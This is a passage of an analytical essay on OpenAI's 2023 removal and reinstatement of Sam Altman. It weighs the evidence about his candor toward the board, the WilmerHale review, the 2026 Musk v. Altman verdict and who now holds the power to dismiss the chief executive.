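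Not all of Sutskever's material came through Murati. He accused Altman of lying to him and Jakub Pachocki, then director of research, by telling them "conflicting things about the way the company would be run". This closely matches Murati's complaint. Some of the other material isn't about honesty and sounds more like a complaint about indecision. Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demands, made when Amodei still worked at OpenAI, to run all of its research and have Brockman fired.

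Sutskever checked very little of this. He wrote that Altman had been "pushed out" of Y Combinator for similar behavior. Murati had told him this after hearing it from Brad Lightcap, but Sutskever did not ask Lightcap about it. He also repeated something Murati had told him about Brockman's departure from an earlier employer, without asking Brockman. He did not speak to Diane Yoon, who had sat in on meetings between Murati and Altman that the memo describes. He suggested in the memo that the directors might talk to two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder, but he did not know whether anyone had.

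Sutskever said that speaking to the people he named "didn't occur to me", and that he "fully believed" what Murati was telling him. He did not cite the need for secrecy, which would have been a respectable reason not to interview many people, since any of them might have warned Altman.

Murati wasn't a disinterested source, either. Reuters reported Sutskever's testimony that he had discussed removing Altman with her "for a long time". Screenshots are better evidence than gossip because readers can judge the original words without trusting whoever supplied them, but someone still chooses which messages to save. Murati, who was unhappy, had collected most of the screenshots the independent directors saw, and Sutskever, who arranged them, had already decided that Altman should go.

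### The Q* rumor

According to Fortune (2024), Reuters reported during the crisis that the removal might be connected to Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), a secret project aimed at AI capable of higher reasoning. For a while, many people believed that Sutskever had seen something frightening in the laboratory and the board had acted to stop it, and "What did Ilya see?" became a running joke in the industry.

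No good evidence has emerged that OpenAI's work on reasoning prompted the removal. The company was doing such work, and in September 2024 it released o1, a model trained to work through problems before answering. But Toner disputed that a technical advance had frightened the directors, and the parts of Sutskever's memo that lawyers examined in his deposition are about lying, rivalries and management. Farrow and Marantz looked for a single explanation, but Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that there was "not one smoking gun", only an accumulation of small, detailed patterns.

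The rumor fit poorly with the board's statement. Removing Altman for poor candor and promising a "seamless transition" would have been a strange response to an alarming discovery. The directors may have been upset that they weren't told of a breakthrough, which would be a complaint about candor, but nobody who voted for the removal has publicly said so.

### "A pattern of behavior"

Under oath, the directors said that the incidents mattered in combination. Toner's phrase "pattern of behavior" covered both Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She testified that a starting point for the decision was Sutskever coming to her with his own concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*). McCauley also testified about the decision, including concerns about how forthcoming Altman had been.

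In 2024, Toner explained why the board took so long to act. She said that Altman "could always come up with some kind of innocuous-sounding explanation", and that after years of this all four directors concluded they "just couldn't believe" what he told them.

There is a sound argument for judging the incidents together. If each of the five main allegations had an even chance of an innocent explanation, and those chances were unrelated, the chance that all five were innocent would be about 3 percent. A board that considers each incident separately and gives its chief executive the benefit of the doubt every time can be misled indefinitely.

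But the chances are related, because Toner is the main public source for four of the allegations and Murati for the fifth. If either of them was unfair to Altman, several entries in the table could be wrong for the same reason. People who already distrust someone also start to collect examples of dishonesty. Farrow recounted that Altman had apparently told colleagues he was a champion ping-pong player and then turned out to be one of the worst in the office. Altman says this was probably a joke. It very likely was, and it's hard to imagine anyone remembering it about a chief executive they trusted.

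The case for a pattern is strongest on the accusations that depend least on anyone's opinion of Altman. One is that the board had no notice of ChatGPT, as two former directors have said. Another is that he didn't disclose that he owned the fund. The accusations about the approvals and the attempt to remove Toner depend much more on exactly what he said and what he believed when he said it.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, opened his cross-examination of Altman by asking, "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman answered, "I believe so." When Molo said that people who had done business with Altman had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that. He also called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

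Altman's most relevant reply is still that he was not trying to deceive the board. If that is true, he did not lie to the directors, but he may still have failed to be consistently candid, as they charged, because a person can do that without intending to deceive anyone. He came close to conceding something like this to The New Yorker. According to Farrow, he talked about having had some problems in this area, having changed, and the deep roots of feeling like a people pleaser. That explanation is kinder than dishonesty, and it fits Murati's complaint about opposite answers to different people fairly well. But if he was telling the directors what he thought they wanted to hear, he wasn't giving them the accurate information they needed.

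## Whether the removal was justified and properly carried out

Asking whether the removal was justified may mean asking whether the directors were entitled to remove Altman, whether they were obliged to, or whether they acted well. These questions can have different answers. For example, an employer may be entitled but not obliged to dismiss a worker who is always late, and may be foolish to do it the day before a deadline.

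OpenAI's directors had the authority to remove Altman. The bylaws let them remove a fellow director without cause, and choosing the chief executive is an ordinary part of a board's job. It is harder to say whether the removal was justified and whether it was properly carried out. The WilmerHale review was the most thorough inquiry into those questions, but OpenAI published only a few paragraphs about its findings.

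### What WilmerHale found

Altman agreed to an investigation as part of the deal that brought him back. Bret Taylor and Lawrence Summers, the two new directors, formed a committee to oversee it. OpenAI (2023) announced on 8 December that Taylor and Summers had interviewed several leading law firms and picked two lawyers from WilmerHale. The firm conducted "dozens of interviews", including with members of the 2023 board, its advisers and OpenAI's executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

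OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm found that a "breakdown in trust" between Altman and the directors led to his removal. It also found that the directors "acted within [their] broad discretion" in dismissing him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". According to the firm, the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or what the company had told investors, customers and business partners.

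WilmerHale was critical of the process. It found that the directors had acted on an "abridged timeframe", without notifying key stakeholders in advance, making a full inquiry, or giving Altman an opportunity to address their concerns. It also found that they had believed removing him would ease "internal management challenges" and had not foreseen that it would destabilize the company.

The summary's finding that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal" means only that the directors who dismissed him could properly have kept him. It leaves open whether dismissing him was a good idea, since a board with broad discretion can decide well or badly without breaking any rule. The summary was easy to read as clearing Altman because OpenAI's board declared its full confidence in him and gave him back his seat.

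A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* (2024) drew a further inference from the phrase. The commenter guessed that lying to the board would mandate removal, and that WilmerHale must therefore have found no evidence of lying. That would follow if WilmerHale had used such a standard, but OpenAI did not disclose the firm's standard. Many boards would weigh even a proven lie against an executive's value to the company.

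Mowshowitz takes a stricter view. He thinks a board must consider dismissing a CEO who lies to it about important things, and must dismiss one who lies to gain control of it. By that standard, the directors had to remove Altman if he lied to get Toner off the board. But the evidence that he did is disputed. The Wall Street Journal gave a milder account, in which directors who compared notes concluded that Altman had left "a misleading perception" of one member's opinion.

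OpenAI's summary contains no finding on whether Altman had been candid with the directors, which is strange because his candor was the subject of the 2023 statement. If WilmerHale had concluded that he was candid, OpenAI would have had good reason to publish that. The omission is therefore evidence against him, but only weak evidence, because lawyers are cautious about declaring publicly whether a client's chief executive misled people, especially when a regulator is asking for documents.

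WilmerHale concluded that the 2023 statement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". OpenAI published this finding after Altman had returned as chief executive, when it had no obvious reason to flatter the people who dismissed him. The finding is good evidence that the complaint about candor was sincere and not a cover for another motive, but it doesn't show that the complaint was correct.

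### The dispute over the review

OpenAI did not publish a full report. According to OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024), the lawyers had "submitted their report" and OpenAI provided a summary of the findings. Farrow and Marantz reported in The New Yorker that many employees and executives had expected a written report but never got one. Altman recalled that the new directors had received oral briefings, although someone involved disputed this. It is therefore unclear how much WilmerHale put in writing.

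Taylor and Summers were not ideal judges of the matter, since they had joined the board under the same deal that restored Altman. If they had decided to remove him, they would have restarted the crisis they had just helped to end. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, testified that he knew of no reason to doubt the two men's independence. He said he had not been close enough to the investigation to judge its integrity.

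Taylor said the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so D'Angelo apparently endorsed a chief executive he had voted to dismiss less than four months earlier. He may have changed his mind about Altman, or he may have thought that the removal was right in November but that a second one in March would be ruinous.

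In May 2024, Toner and McCauley wrote in The Economist that they stood by the decision. Kachwala (2024), in *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*, reported that they stood by it because the board's role was to supervise the company independently and defend its mission of serving the public. They thought later events, including Altman's return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff, were a bad sign for OpenAI's experiment in governing itself.

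Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine a few days later. They rejected the two women's account of events, wrote that both had given "ample input" to WilmerHale's review, and regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" it had examined. They mainly argued that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern "necessitated" replacing Altman.

This reply largely fails to address the complaint. Toner had said when she left the board that the decision was about supervising the company, and Mowshowitz noticed that dishonesty toward the board was not among the causes WilmerHale ruled out. He overstated the point slightly, because Toner did accuse Altman of giving inaccurate accounts of OpenAI's safety processes. But that accusation is also about honesty, and the published findings do not contradict it.

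Taylor and Summers also said that in six months of "nearly daily contact" with the company, they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". They deserve to be believed about their impression, but it is weak evidence about how candid he was with the old board in 2023. Altman had just lost his job over candor, so he had a strong incentive to be candid with the next board. Directors are also badly placed to notice what a chief executive leaves out, which was the old board's difficulty.

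### Was there a "deliberative review process"?

The 2023 board's description of its process as "deliberative" is fair enough. Sutskever talked to the independent directors about Altman before he wrote his memo, and they asked him for evidence. The directors also heard complaints from Murati, and some compared notes on their separate conversations with Altman. Toner said they were already seriously discussing his dismissal in October.

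"Review" is much harder to defend, because a reader would take it to mean that somebody had checked the allegations. Sutskever had checked very little of what Murati told him for the memo, and he did not know of any director who had checked it. As far as he knew, no director spoke to Peter Welinder, a colleague whom the memo listed as a witness. He also could not recall the directors discussing whether to interview the people the memo named.

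Sutskever may not have known everything the other three directors did, as he rarely dealt with Toner or McCauley outside board meetings. But WilmerHale had access to most of the people involved and also found that the board had not conducted a full inquiry.

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever in his deposition whether the process had been correct. "One thing I can say is that the process was rushed," he answered, and he blamed this on the board being "inexperienced" in "board matters". He was not a detached critic, since he had sat on that board, had supplied its main document, and thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees. But his criticism applied equally to himself, and he made it under oath. He also said that secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The directors had 52 pages of secondhand knowledge and, as far as anyone has shown, did not investigate further.

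None of this means that the directors acted in bad faith. Taylor himself told reporters that the review had "concluded the board acted in good faith", according to OODA Loop. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection*, argues that the directors proved their good faith when nearly all the staff threatened to leave, by giving up their seats and restoring Altman instead of letting the company dissolve.

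### Secrecy against a fuller inquiry

The directors had a serious reason for moving fast and telling almost nobody. Sutskever's fear that Altman would make the discussions "disappear" was realistic, because the removal needed all four of their votes and Altman was already trying to force one of the four off the board. WilmerHale's later inquiry took three months, and nobody could have kept dozens of interviews secret from the chief executive for that long.

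The New Yorker reported that after the removal, Altman went home and planned his return with a legal team, the communications consultant Chris Lehane and Brian Chesky, the head of Airbnb. If he could organize a comeback that quickly after losing his job, the fear that he could have stopped the directors while he still had it was probably justified.

The directors could also say that they knew how Altman would reply. In Toner's account, he had given innocent-sounding explanations for years, and they had stopped believing them. This is the best defense of their decision not to hear him, but it applies only to incidents they had already raised with him. He had never seen the memo, and he might have had a useful response to, for example, the charge that he misreported legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo. Jason Kwon, who gave the advice, might have had one too.

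A fuller inquiry would have helped the directors as well as Altman. They would have found out which of Sutskever's allegations were weak, and the findings would have helped them give a convincing explanation to executives who demanded one. Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI employee whose opinion Mowshowitz relayed, thought that the directors meant well and that dismissing Altman was the wrong choice but not an unreasonable one. He also thought that even if it had been right, they owed everyone affected a clear and convincing explanation.

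The directors could have kept their plans secret and still held an inquiry, because they needed secrecy only until they had voted. They could have met privately, suspended Altman, and announced the same day that an outside law firm would investigate and hear his side. This would have protected their votes and given the staff a reason for his absence without the board having to publish evidence. Employees might also have been less inclined to threaten to resign, since a suspension can be lifted.

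An outside investigation before a final decision might also have failed. Altman would have had three months to rally support instead of five days, and Microsoft and Thrive would have wanted him back just as much. But removing him immediately had the same weakness and left the directors with less to say in their defense. OpenAI got its outside investigation only after Altman had returned, when a finding against him would have been hardest to act on.

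In a January 2025 blog post, Altman called the episode a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, including himself. At the trial in 2026, he called it an "incredible betrayal". Both descriptions could be true, but the blog post is more useful here because in it he conceded that some of the fault was his.

### What the court and the regulators settled

*Musk v. Altman* produced most of the sworn evidence about the removal, but the jury did not rule on that evidence. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that nine jurors deliberated for two hours on 18 May 2026 and found unanimously that Musk had sued after the three-year time limit. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed with it and dismissed his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment as "untimely".

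Neither the judge nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit mission or whether Altman had been candid with his board. Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reported that former directors criticized Altman's honesty and integrity in their testimony. The jurors could have believed that testimony and still returned the same verdict.

Musk had also asked for Altman's removal as chief executive, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), so a win might have led a court to remove Altman, whom the directors had removed only briefly. The legal grounds would have been different, because Musk's case was about promises concerning OpenAI's charitable purpose, while the directors' complaint was about what Altman told them. Musk wrote on social media that he planned to appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The judge suggested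 that an appeal would be difficult because the timing of his suit was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, had begun its own inquiry much earlier. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the SEC was investigating whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. According to the report, the SEC sent the company a subpoena in December 2023 and was studying Altman's internal communications.

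The SEC inquiry was probably less serious for Altman than it sounds. The American Bankruptcy Institute carried more of the same report, in which some people familiar with the inquiry called it a predictable response to the board's statement. When a board announces that its chief executive has not been candid and won't say about what, a regulator may well wonder whether he misled investors too. One of the sources said the SEC had not identified any specific statement by Altman as misleading.

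The SEC inquiry is not publicly known to have led to charges against Altman or OpenAI. This doesn't clear them, because the SEC can drop an inquiry without announcing it. The inquiry concerned what investors were told, and Altman could have been honest with them and still have misled his board. WilmerHale found that statements to investors played no part in the decision to remove him.

### Who can remove the chief executive now

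In October 2025 OpenAI reorganized, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California let it proceed on conditions that kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control. The business is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. It has its own board, which the foundation appoints and can remove.

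In a Delaware corporation, the board ordinarily hires and dismisses the chief executive. Directors who wanted Altman out could dismiss him by a vote of the company's board. If the company's directors refused, the foundation could replace them with people who would. Investors now hold ordinary shares, but unlike shareholders in most companies, they do not choose the board.

The formal power to dismiss the chief executive has therefore survived, but its use is now harder to imagine. In *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, Olson (2026) wrote that the nonprofit's new directors were putting OpenAI under more pressure to deliver returns, and saw "little chance of another dramatic termination". The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that, by the time of the verdict, the company was worth $852 billion and preparing for what could be one of the largest stock market flotations ever. Dismissing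 the chief executive without explanation would now upset many more people than it did in 2023.

Some of the changes the board adopted in March 2024 address the earlier problem of how directors find out what they need to know. OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A worried executive could now raise a complaint through the hotline instead of sending a disappearing email. But the directors would still have to investigate the complaint, and if they wanted to dismiss Altman over it, they would need to persuade the staff to stay.
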